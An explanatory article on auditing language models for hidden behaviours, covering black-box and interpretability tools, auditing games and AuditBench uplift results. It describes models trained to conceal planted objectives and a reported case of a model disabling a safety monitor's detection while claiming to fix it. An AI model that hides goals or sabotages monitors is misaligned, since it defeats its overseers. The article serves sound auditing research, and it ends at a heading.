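# Why investigative tools that help AI auditors may not help human auditors, and vice versa

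## What is an investigative tool, and who uses it to check an AI system?

People and, increasingly, AI agents search AI models and computer code for hidden faults. Both use investigative tools, meaning anything that produces, sorts or displays evidence about the system under investigation, such as a chat window with extra controls, a search over saved conversations, or a readout of the numbers inside a model. Researchers often judge such a tool by how much it raises an AI agent's success rate, because an agent, unlike a person, can repeat the same test thousands of times. But a tool that helps agents may help people less, or not at all, and results from people may not apply to agents either.

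### One audit, two kinds of auditor

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to secretly favour researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The model gives them only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. Further training taught it not to admit this. An auditor who knows none of this must find out what is wrong with the model.

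An auditor is a person or an AI agent that investigates a model or a piece of code for faults. The target model is the model under investigation.

A person would probably begin by asking the model whether it has any hidden habits, and the model would politely say no. The person might then send a business plan with an obvious flaw, an essay and some clumsy code. The model would point out the flaw and criticize the essay and code fairly, since none of these messages mention Anthropic, and the person could spend an hour this way without finding a hidden habit. Suppose the person also has a tool that makes the model write the kind of message a user would send, instead of a reply. The samples include lines such as "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems", which Sheshadri and colleagues quote from one of their audits. A person who spots the pattern would paste a similar line above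 the business plan, send it again and compare the two reviews.

An AI auditor, or investigator agent, is a language model that runs an investigation by itself over many steps. The one in AuditBench is Claude Haiku 4.5. Like a person using a chat interface, it can set the target's standing instructions, send messages and carry on long conversations. It uses any extra tool by issuing a command, and it receives the output as text. Once the agent has written 25,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), it must narrow its findings to ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. In the version that Sheshadri and colleagues described on their blog, the agent also keeps a research log and a list of hypotheses, because they wanted it to work as a thoughtful human investigator would. They run the agent 16 times for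 each pairing of target and tools, starting afresh each time.

### Auditing games

In an ordinary audit, nobody knows beforehand what faults the model has. If an auditor finds none, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the auditor missed something. Researchers avoid this problem with auditing games, in which one team gives a model a known fault and auditors who haven't been told about it try to find it. The team can then mark each auditor's answer right or wrong.

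Anthropic has used one such game several times. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the target as a variant of the model Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. All of these habits stem from one hidden motive, which is to exploit errors in the reward model, the automatic grader that scores a model's answers during training. The auditor must uncover this motive to win, and noticing a single habit leaves most of that work undone.

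Researchers who plant a fault in a model need to check that it took hold, because otherwise an auditor's failure could simply mean that there was nothing to find. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play the party game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word such as "gold" without ever writing it. They used 300 conversations that were full of hints but never contained the word, so the model had to infer it. Further examples trained the model to withhold the word when a user pressed for it. They then asked the model to give hints about any word, and checked whether it chose the secret one.

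Games also differ in what counts as winning. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor had two hours to examine five models, three of which sabotaged work at Anthropic and two of which were benign. He had to tell them apart, so a false alarm was as much an error as a miss. An automated agent had already held many test conversations with each model and scored them for worrying behaviour. He read the highest-scoring ones, then gave each model a probability of being a saboteur. The scoring was as much an investigative tool as any readout of a model's internals, because he used it to choose what to read first.

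Tests with a known answer are somewhat artificial. Cywiński and colleagues planted their secrets in a single round of training, and they point out that a secret that arises more organically may be spread more widely through a model and be harder to extract. Auditing games test tools on planted faults, so a tool's record in them is only indirect evidence of how well it would find natural ones.

### Uplift and transfer

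A tool's uplift is an auditor's success rate with the tool minus the same auditor's success rate without it:

$$U = P(\text{success with the tool}) - P(\text{success without the tool})$$

Suppose an agent finds the fault in 4 of 16 runs by chat alone and in 10 of 16 with the tool. The uplift is 6/16, or 37.5 percentage points. Uplift can be negative, such as when a tool sends the auditor after false leads. It can also be measured on tasks other than finding a planted fault. *Would This Change Your Answer* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether having the tool makes an agent better at predicting how a change to the prompt will change the target's behaviour.

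Uplift always depends on both the tool and the auditor using it. A static evaluation checks only whether the tool's output contains the relevant evidence. A list of 200 words with the answer in 140th place might well pass, but the evaluation doesn't test whether a particular auditor would pick that word out.

Measuring how much a tool helps human auditors is laborious, for reasons Anthropic researchers gave in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 report on three AI auditors. A person who has played an auditing game once knows the answer and can't play it again. People also vary in skill, and recruiting enough experts for a statistically meaningful result is nearly impossible. Agents avoid these problems because researchers can start many copies from an identical state, give half of them the tool, and compare averages. But the researchers warned that their agents sometimes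 struggled with tasks a person would not, such as keeping track of a long investigation, and that this limited what they could conclude about which tools would help human auditors.

Their warning is about transfer, which means that a finding about uplift for one kind of auditor also holds for the other. A weak finding may transfer even when a stronger one doesn't. For example, a tool could help both agents and people, but help one group ten times as much as the other. A team deciding which tool to build needs the further finding that one tool helps more than another.

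### Tools that use only what goes in and comes out

A black-box tool uses only the target's inputs and outputs. Examples include ordinary chat and some more unusual ways of feeding text to a model. The unusual methods work because a chat model processes a conversation as one long document, with markers showing where each speaker begins, and generates text that is likely to come next.

In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Cywiński and colleagues ask a model for its secret and begin its answer with "My secret is:", hoping that the most likely continuation is the secret.

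Sampling the user's turn means giving the model the marker that opens a user's message and letting it write that message. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, who introduced the technique, suspected that training a model to keep a secret mainly affects how it behaves as the assistant, and that the secrecy may lapse when it writes as someone else. The line about being a researcher from Anthropic is an example of such output. Text completion drops the chat format altogether. In one check, Sheshadri and colleagues gave their models the single word "Dear" and collected the letters they wrote.

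With all of these tools, the auditor has to think up the inputs. Scaffolded tools do part of that work. Those in AuditBench use another model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts, run the target on each one, and return all the results. The auditor only has to give a hint about what to look for.

### Tools that reach inside the model

A white-box tool reads or changes the target's internal activations or weights. Weights are the fixed numbers that training produces. Activations are temporary numbers that a language model computes as it passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, typically several thousand long. These lists encode what the model has computed so far, but people can't read them directly. The tools below differ mainly in how they make the lists readable.

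To choose its next token, a model multiplies the activation from its final layer by a fixed matrix, which yields a score for every entry in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to earlier layers. If $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$ and $W$ is the matrix, then $\text{softmax}(W h_\ell)$ gives a rough probability for each vocabulary entry at that layer. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) shows the output for a Taboo model whose secret word is "smile". The word's probability peaks around layers 30 to 37, though the model never writes it. Other readouts are much messier. A later paper by Cywiński and colleagues prints the top 200 words for a model that had learned in training that its user was male but would not disclose this. The list includes "Steve", "Jason", "Mike" and Indonesian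 and Turkish words for a man, but also "Career", "Women" and "Tips".

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features, chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept, and people or language models label it from the texts that activate it most. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic describes the best known of these as responding to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. An auditor gets a list of such labels. In AuditBench, the labels for a target model that argues against AI regulation included "AI governance and oversight".

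Many features are active on almost any text, so somebody has to sort the list. Cywiński and colleagues rank each feature $f$ by

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log(1/d_f)$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is how strongly the feature is active, on average, at the chosen tokens and $d_f$ is how often it is active in text generally. Common features sink and unusual ones rise. Even so, when a user asked a model with a concealed belief that the user was female about posture at a desk, the resulting list put "references to women and their rights" close to a feature for knee-ligament injuries. The auditor has to decide which of the two is the clue.

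Steering vectors change a model's activations instead of reading them. Researchers record the activations for two contrasting texts, such as an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question, and subtract the deceptive activations from the honest ones. They then add a multiple of the difference while the model writes, $h' = h + \alpha\,(h_{\text{honest}} - h_{\text{deceptive}})$, which is meant to make its replies more honest. In AuditBench, the auditor sees the normal and steered replies together. In a harmless example, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, steered a model as it finished a couplet about a carrot. The unsteered line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and one steered version ended with "a ferocious mouse".

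An activation oracle is a second language model, fine-tuned to accept the target's activations as part of its prompt and answer questions about them in plain language. The prompt contains placeholder tokens, and the software adds the target's activations at those positions, rescaled to match the size of the oracle's own. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) take activations from a Taboo model whose word is "tree" as it starts a reply. When they ask the oracle about these activations, its answers give both the model's goal and the word. However, according to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text alone, in which case the auditor could have learned as much from the transcript.

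A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without the auditor having to ask a question. It has two models: a verbalizer, which turns an activation $h$ into a passage of text, and a reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation $\hat{h}$. Training minimizes $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$, on the reasoning that a text must capture some of the activation's content if the activation can be rebuilt from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained such a text for the end of the couplet's first line, which finishes with "grab it". The text already described a verse about a rabbit, but it also quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Because of such inventions, Anthropic's researchers read these texts for their themes and don't rely on single claims. They have a lot to read, since each activation yields hundreds of tokens.

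### Code review and red-teaming

Code review has the same parts as a model audit. The investigator is a human or AI reviewer, the target is a piece of software, the tools include search, debuggers and automatic review comments, and the hidden fault is a bug or deliberate sabotage. One of the transcripts that Treutlein and colleagues published would make a fair test of a reviewer. A model was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It rewrote the functions that load the monitor's warning patterns so that they returned empty lists, then reported the service fixed. This change would stop the crashes, but a reviewer has to notice that it would also stop the monitor from detecting anything.

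In red-teaming, investigators attack a model to make it misbehave. The tool might be a generator of hostile prompts, and the fault is a weakness in the model's safeguards. Red-teaming can closely resemble auditing. In Petri, an automated system from Anthropic, an agent can send messages, set the target's instructions, prefill its replies and roll back the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript. Red-teamers seldom need anyone to plant a fault, because a harmful reply is enough to show that the safeguards failed, and a judge can recognize one from the transcript. They therefore usually measure success by the number of attacks that worked, whereas auditing games measure it by correct diagnoses. A tool that only increases the number of attempts can produce more successful attacks without helping anyone understand the fault.

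## Why might a tool help one kind of auditor and not the other?

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) defended the habit of judging tools by how much they help AI agents. Marks argued that auditing researchers should see it as their job to "build tools which increase auditing agent performance" on a standard set of tests. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, replied that a tool could improve agents' performance and still be of little use to a person. Greenblatt made this point in only three sentences, so it needs explaining.

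### Marks's proposal

Marks started by comparing alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, with other branches of machine learning. People who design model architectures try to lower perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and people who work on speed try to increase how much text a system can process per second. Researchers don't consider these measures perfect, but they agree that improving them is probably progress. Alignment research had no similar measures. Marks wrote that newcomers did not know what to work on, and that the field deferred to a few senior figures who did not all agree with each other. A researcher halfway through a project could hardly tell whether it was going well, and would mostly find out from how people received the finished paper.

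Marks thought the auditing agents that he and others at Anthropic had just published could supply the missing number. Researchers normally test a new technique for model diffing, or finding the differences between two versions of a model, by running it on some models and judging whether the results seem to match real differences. Marks suggested giving the technique to an agent and counting how often the agent discovers that a model trained on insecure code has become misaligned well beyond coding. He suggested the same test for fuzzing, which adds random noise to a model's activations so that it may reveal something it would normally suppress. The inventors of fuzzing and related techniques had each built their own evaluation, so nobody could compare the methods. He wrote that good results with an agent would probably persuade him and his colleagues to use such a technique in audits of new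 models before release.

Transfer matters at that last step because, under this proposal, tools are chosen for real audits based on agents' scores, but people also take part in those audits.

Marks called his statement bold, but he claimed only that agents' success has the right form for a measure of progress. An appendix to *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* lists what was still missing, starting with tests, since only one good game for open-ended audits existed at the time. He also suggested testing agents on faults that had arisen naturally, such as the flattery in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. Researchers have since taken up much of the programme. AuditBench supplied 56 target models. To show that natural-language autoencoders were useful for auditing, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, including Marks, gave them to agents and compared the agents' success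 with that of agents using other tools.

### Greenblatt's objection

Greenblatt replied in a comment on Marks's post that current AI systems differ a good deal from people, and that future systems that are not much more capable will too. A tool might help agents by letting them find a fault with less effort, less agency (roughly, initiative) or less need to notice something. If agents lack these abilities, the tool could make a huge difference to their success. People would gain only marginally, because they "could just apply more effort".

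Suppose a tool sorts 300 saved conversations and puts the most suspicious at the top. An agent that stops after reading ten conversations would do far better with the sorted list. A person who was going to read all 300 anyway would save an afternoon, but would find the same fault without the tool.

Greenblatt thought that work guided by agents' results could still transfer substantially. He worried more that the target models in these tests would not resemble the misaligned models he most feared. Marks answered only that worry, confirming that good target models take a lot of resources to build. Nobody in the thread responded to the point about effort.

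Greenblatt's argument is most convincing for a person with a week to spend on one model, and much less convincing for someone working to a release date. In the sabotage game that Treutlein and colleagues ran, an automated agent had produced about 2,100 transcripts and the human auditor had two hours. He would have had less than four seconds for each transcript if he had tried to read them all, so a tool that saved him effort also helped him find faults.

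### Tools that help everyone

Fabien Roger, who works at Anthropic, argued in a comment on the same post that an auditing method usually succeeds against a given target either almost always or almost never. He therefore thinks the valuable research is to build targets that defeat every existing method, and then find a method that works on them. He seemed to care far less about whether a tool raises an agent's success rate from 50 to 60 percent than about whether it "obviously helps a ton". If he is right, it hardly matters who the auditor is. Researchers could try the tool themselves, even knowing the answer, as long as they made an honest effort not to cheat.

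Roger's example was a search of the target's training data by meaning instead of by exact words, in the game with the model that exploits its reward model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, first ran that game with four teams of people, three of which found the hidden motive. Roger's impression was that the techniques ranked in much the same order whether they were tried by the researchers or by people or agents who did not know the answer. The agents' results are consistent with his view of the search, which *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* lists, together with interpretability tools, as key to winning.

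But this target suits the search unusually well. Marks admits in a footnote that the model's training data includes documents that more or less state what is wrong with it. An auditor who finds one has little left to work out, so it is not surprising that the search helps both human and AI auditors.

Marks agreed with Roger that building the targets is the hard part, but defended the agents as practical because they let a single researcher run a game several times during a project to check progress. He also took intermediate scores more seriously than Roger did, though he said he might change his mind.

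Averages can hide the difference between their positions. A tool that raises the success rate from 0 to 100 percent on one target in ten, and does nothing for the other nine, has an average uplift of 10 points, as does a tool that raises it from 50 to 60 percent on every target. Roger's argument gives some reason to expect the first tool, but not the second, to work for people as well, so anyone studying transfer should look at the results for each target.

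### Ngo's objection to the number itself

Richard Ngo, who had previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, disliked the proposal for a more general reason. He argued that great science comes from new ways of describing a subject, and that nobody can use a score to rank these against the old ways. Physicists after Galileo, for example, would not have known which metric to improve to reach the physics that followed. Ngo wanted junior researchers to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, and feared they would spend their time optimizing a proxy someone else had designed. He said a bad metric was worse than none because it misleads people.

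Marks accepted that last claim outright. He said he was not recommending metrics in general, and asked Ngo for arguments about the one he had proposed. He also thought a number could vindicate deep understanding. His example was the atomic physicists of 1945, who convinced everyone their insights were real by producing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

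Greenblatt's remark about effort is the kind of argument Marks was asking for, though neither of them said so. If people are going to use the tools, and agents' success does not track people's success, then the metric is bad in the sense that both Marks and Ngo accept. It would lead researchers to build the wrong tools even as scores on it improved.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team later described a similar experience in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, improving scores such as approximation error without knowing what a lower but still imperfect error was good for. It now recommends proxy tasks, which are concrete tasks that stand in for the real goal, and suggests choosing them by asking whether success at the task would make you believe you had come closer to the goal. If the task is to increase agents' uplift, somebody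 who wants agents to audit models well should answer yes, but somebody who wants to help human auditors should answer yes only if they have grounds to expect transfer.

### If agents run the audits

One could also argue that the problem will go away because people will stop doing audits. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* warns that audits take a great deal of researchers' time, and that unassisted people may not keep up as companies release more models and each one needs more checking. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that capable agents could help to audit new models before release. If agents do most of the work, how much a tool helps them matters in its own right, not as a proxy for how much it would help people, which becomes a minor concern.

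Agents also differ too much from one another to be treated as one kind of auditor. Greenblatt's reasoning applies to the difference between a weak agent and a strong one as well as to the difference between an agent and a person. A tool that makes up for one model's lack of persistence is less useful once its successor is persistent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the way they packaged a tool mattered as much as the technique inside it, and they expect this may change as agents improve. Their measurements come from Claude Haiku 4.5, so a company that plans to audit with a much stronger model can't assume the results will transfer, even if no person uses the tools.

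Human auditors are also still part of the process. In the sabotage game, the automated agent working alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but the agent lost these findings when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report, because all five models also misbehaved erratically in other ways. The human auditor caught both by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Treutlein and colleagues add that the agent would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had been as well behaved as Anthropic's released ones. In this case, then, a tool that helped the human auditor read faster would have been useful.

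A tool that relies on a person noticing more than an AI would does not help if that person only approves the AI's work. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents suggest attacks, judge the target's replies and draft the report. The human auditors often accepted the judgements and drafts with little change.

### An audit as a series of probes

A simple formula makes the argument about effort and noticing easier to check. An auditor makes $k$ probes. A probe is one attempt to bring out evidence, such as a message to the target or a look at a readout. Each probe surfaces evidence of the fault with probability $s$. If the evidence is there, the auditor notices it with probability $n$, and having noticed it, turns it into the right hypothesis with probability $h$. One probe therefore succeeds with probability $snh$ and fails with probability $1 - snh$. If the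 probes are independent, all of them fail with probability $(1 - snh)^k$, so

$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - (1 - snh)^k$$

Greenblatt's terms match these variables fairly well. Effort is mostly $k$ and noticing is $n$. Agency has no symbol of its own, but it affects how many probes the auditor makes and how many of them use the tool. A static evaluation measures something close to $s$ alone, so a tool can pass one and still not help an auditor with a low $n$ or $h$.

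When $snh$ is small, the formula is very close to $1 - e^{-ksnh}$, which depends only on the product of the four numbers, so tripling any one of them has almost the same effect as tripling any other. More effort can therefore substitute for a tool. If a tool triples an auditor's chance of noticing, the auditor could do about as well without it by running three times as many probes.

### Three invented tools

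The numbers in this example are invented. An agent and a person audit the same target, and for both, one probe in fifty turns up evidence, so $s = 0.02$. The agent has $n = 0.3$ and $h = 0.5$ and makes 20 probes, so its chance of success is $1 - 0.997^{20}$, or 5.8%. The person has $n = 0.9$ and $h = 0.8$ and makes 60 probes, for a chance of $1 - 0.9856^{60}$, or 58.1%. The agent would need about 290 probes to match the person's chance of success.

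Tool A highlights suspicious passages in the target's replies. It raises the agent's chance of noticing, $n$, from 0.3 to 0.9, but it doesn't help the person, whose $n$ is already 0.9.

Tool B attaches a long readout to every reply, which raises $s$ to 0.06 for both auditors. The agent reads it easily, but the person takes so long to read it that they have time for 15 probes instead of 60.

Tool C is a special way of questioning the target, and the auditor has to choose it for each probe. It also raises $s$ to 0.06, but only on the probes that use it. The agent tries it once and goes back to ordinary chat, while the person uses it for 30 of the 60 probes.

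| | Agent's success | Agent's uplift (points) | Person's success | Person's uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra tool | 5.8% | | 58.1% | |
| Tool A (highlights evidence) | 16.5% | +10.7 | 58.1% | 0 |
| Tool B (long readout) | 16.5% | +10.7 | 48.4% | −9.7 |
| Tool C (auditor must choose it) | 6.4% | +0.6 | 82.8% | +24.7 |

A team that tested only on agents would rank A and B equal and discard C, which is by far the best tool for the human auditor. More runs would not easily correct this mistake. AuditBench runs its agent 896 times with each tool, and even then the standard error on a difference between two success rates near 6% is about 1.1 points, so an uplift of 0.6 points would be indistinguishable from zero.

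Tool B is closer to helping the person than the table suggests. The person would do as well with the tool as without it if reading its output left time for 20 probes, and would succeed 92.9% of the time if it left time for all 60. A better summary of the same output could therefore make the tool very helpful instead of harmful, without changing what it finds.

That figure of 92.9% also shows why uplift in percentage points is hard to compare between auditors. If no time is lost, tripling $s$ adds 34.8 points for the person and only 10.7 for the agent, although it has the same effect on every probe. A very diligent person who made 200 probes would succeed 94.5% of the time unaided and could gain at most 5.5 points, which is the situation Greenblatt had in mind. By the formula, tripling $s$ adds most (about 38 points) for an auditor who already succeeds 42% of the time, and less for one who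 is much better or worse. A tool may therefore show a large uplift for one group and a small one for the other merely because the groups started with different success rates.

Roger's tools belong at the high end of the scale, where $s$ is large. If a tool raised $s$ to 0.5 on every probe, the agent would succeed 79.0% of the time and the person almost always, despite their differences. But an agent that used the tool for only one of its 20 probes would still succeed just 12.6% of the time, so Roger's argument depends on the auditor actually using the tool.

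### Where real agents lose the evidence

AI agents often don't use the tools they are given, or don't use them well. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues offered the agent text completion, and in two thirds of the runs the agent never used it. Agents with the prefilling tool did use it, but often to start the target's reply with words the target would probably have written anyway. A test that averages over such runs measures the agent's habits as much as the tool's usefulness.

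Tool B also has a counterpart, but in this case the agent is the one hindered. Agents that read summaries of Petri's earlier conversations with the target went on to probe the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, the agent used its probes to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. In the invented example, long output takes up a person's time but has no downside for an agent, which was not true here. Researchers have to measure which auditor a long readout hinders more.

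Some failures are due to a low $h$. One AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. Its sparse-autoencoder labels included "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which points almost directly to the fault, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes absurdly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm, but the agents interpreted it as flattery. A person might have made the connection, but AuditBench had no human auditors, so its results do not show whether the low $h$ is due to the agents or the task.

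### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only right hypotheses, but a probe can also produce a wrong one, and the auditor then has to choose between them. If every probe has a 2% chance of starting a convincing false lead, a person who makes 60 probes has about a 70% chance of meeting at least one. More probing therefore brings more false leads along with more evidence. The harm they do depends on the rules. AuditBench allows ten guesses, so a few wrong ones matter little, whereas in the sabotage game an accusation against a harmless model counted as an error. A tool can also generate false leads by itself. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misalignment that they did not have, and on one group of AuditBench targets the agents that used this steering did 11 points worse than agents with chat alone. A sceptical person might dismiss such confessions, or might be just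 as misled by them.

Probes are not independent either. If the person's 60 probes are 12 ideas, each tried in five slightly different wordings that all work or fail together, the person's chance of success falls from 58.1% to 16.0%. Tools can make this better or worse. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, suggestions from an AI agent introduced human auditors to attacks they had not thought of, but could also narrow what they tried afterwards. Agents can narrow their own search too, and the ones at Anthropic tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Running an agent for longer or starting more copies adds less than the formula implies if the same ideas keep recurring.

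Finally, auditors learn as they go. An auditor who sees the target write a line in the voice of an Anthropic researcher can put that line into the next message, and $s$ for that message is much higher than 0.02. Marks observed that almost all the work of an audit goes into forming the hypothesis, and that testing it is relatively easy. A tool that supplies one good early clue may therefore be more useful than its average effect on $s$ suggests, if the auditor follows it up. People also carry what they learn from one audit to the next. Someone who has read feature labels for ten models will have some idea which labels turn up everywhere and can be ignored. The agents in AuditBench start every run afresh, so their scores reflect how useful a tool is to an auditor who has never used it.

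## Which tools help AI agents uncover a model's hidden behaviour?

Most of the evidence comes from two projects. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers described three AI auditors in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. In 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues used AuditBench to compare 12 tools on 56 target models. Their agents did best with tools that wrote most of the prompts for them. Tools that read the target model's internals helped agents with some targets but hindered them with others.

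### Anthropic's three agents

The 2025 investigator agent carries out a whole audit by itself. It can talk to the target, search its training data and read its internals to work out what is wrong. The evaluation agent builds a test of how often a model shows a behaviour that researchers describe, such as flattery. In 88% of runs, the test could distinguish a model with the behaviour from one without it. The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations with a target in parallel. It brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to read.

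In the game where the target model secretly exploits errors in its reward model, the investigator agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Single agents tended to get stuck on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%.

Pooling could have helped more than it did. According to Wyatt Boyer's reading-group notes on *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the coordinating agent started from ten randomly chosen reports. If each report had an independent 13% chance of being right, at least one of the ten would be right 75% of the time ($1 - 0.87^{10}$). So the coordinator probably often had a correct report and didn't recognise it. More effort by the investigators would not fix that, but a person reading the same ten reports might.

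Training data search and interpretability tools mattered most for winning, and both may have worked for the same reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the 2025 agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own data, but failed with one whose training data left out the planted documents about reward models. They worry that the autoencoder was just a complicated way to search for incriminating text. If they are right, the 2025 result is good evidence that access to the training data helps auditors, but weak evidence that reading a model's internals does. The people who won the same game also won by finding the planted documents.

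When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replayed the game with a newer agent, copies that could search only the pretraining data (the text used in the first, largest stage of training) did better than copies that could search all the training data. The agents seemed to assume that misalignment comes from the later stages, so they mostly searched data from those stages when they could. Agents without the later data searched for something like "reward model" and found the planted documents almost at once. A human expert might well make the same assumption and lose time the same way.

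### A run of 781 turns

Anthropic published the full transcript of one 2025 run. It has 781 turns, counting both the agent's comments and its tool calls. The agent first checked its notes folder to see whether it had already started the investigation. The folder was empty, so the agent created a log and then asked the target model how it was that day.

By turn 30 the agent suspected a commercial bias because the target kept recommending things like bottled water. At turn 126 it searched the training data and found a fictional Oxford study of reward-model biases. By turn 132 it had concluded that training on this research had caused the behaviour, which is essentially correct.

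The agent then continued for almost 650 more turns. It found traces of odd behaviour in conversations about beekeeping, sewing and coin collecting, and concluded that no study of reward models could explain them. In its final report, it attributed the odd behaviour, with 95% confidence, to fabricated content across nearly all areas of human knowledge, and listed 139 behaviours. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the fictional study describes only 52 biases. Some of the later entries on the agent's list, such as "Cross-modal consistency despite format differences", are not really behaviours.

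This agent made plenty of effort, so Greenblatt's point about effort does not apply to it. Its most useful tool was a search, which it used well at turn 126, but it was poor at judging when to stop. A tool for pruning a list of findings would have improved its report, but would do less for a person who was inclined to stop at turn 132.

Another weakness of the agents, according to Boyer's notes, was that they did not page through long tool results. If a search returns its best match on the second page, a person will probably scroll down to it, but an agent may never see it. The order of the results therefore matters more when the auditor is an agent.

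### The targets in AuditBench

One game with one target can't show whether a tool works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, which they trained to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours appear in almost any conversation, such as flattering users or trying to make them emotionally attached. Others need a trigger; for example, one model invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety, and another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

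They planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which researchers noticed the behaviour in PRISM-4. The model adopts the behaviour even though these documents only describe it and don't demonstrate it.

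Many of the resulting models confessed too readily to be good targets. On their blog, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on transcripts on about 9%. To stop this, they had an automated red-teamer elicit confessions and another model rewrite the replies to hide the behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning then trained the target to imitate the rewritten replies. A harsher method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession produced 56 models.

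When Sheshadri and colleagues checked the agents' transcripts, they noticed that many of the KTO models would finish a reply and then write the user's next message. About 11% of the KTO training examples mistakenly ended with a user's message instead of the assistant's. This could have revealed the information that user sampling is meant to extract, even to auditors who weren't using that tool. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment, so the figures in their paper replace the slightly different ones on their blog.

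### Success with each tool

An agent that could only chat with the target identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The table compares this rate with the rates for several of the tools, averaged over all 56 models.

| Tool given to the agent | Success rate | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% | |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% | +17.7 |
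| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% | −1.0 to −0.5 |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 |

Each tool had 896 runs, so the standard error of the difference between two of these rates is a little over two percentage points. The results for the three plain tools are therefore statistically indistinguishable from those for chat alone. The harm from honesty steering is far too large to be chance, and the harm from Petri's summaries is probably real too.

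The comparison between the plain and scaffolded versions of text completion is the most informative one for transfer between AI and human auditors. Both versions give the agent the same access to the target, so the whole difference of about 23 points comes from the number and quality of the openings the target receives. A patient person with the plain tool could, in principle, write all the openings by hand, which is the kind of substitution Greenblatt had in mind.

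The scaffolding supplies a good deal of advice as well as patience. Sheshadri and colleagues print the instructions for the model that writes the prompts. The advice for prefilling is to start the target's reply as a diary entry, a debug log or a private thought, and to break off mid-sentence, as in "my real goal is to". A person who had never tried prefilling could spend hours discovering that this works. The scaffolded tool probably helps a novice for much the same reason that it helps an agent, and helps an expert mainly by saving time.

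The results also differ widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. Petri's summaries look useless in the table, but agents that had them recognised the model that defers to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, against 17 with chat alone. For the model that withholds information when a user might harm an animal, the number fell from 60 with chat alone to 37 with the summaries. So the summaries changed which behaviours the agents found more than how many. An auditor who chatted with the target for a while before opening the summaries might get the benefit of both, and a person could easily decide to work in that order.

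Other tools are decisive for a single behaviour. On the models with the milder training against confession, agents with scaffolded user sampling exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, while none of the white-box tools helped. Another model was trained on documents to argue against AI regulation, then given the same milder training against confession. Agents using chat alone exposed its behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders raised this to 8, activation oracles to 14, and scaffolded prefilling or text completion to 15. Fabien Roger argues that a method usually works either almost always or almost never, which fits these cases fairly well, except for the autoencoders.

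### How the target's training changes the ranking

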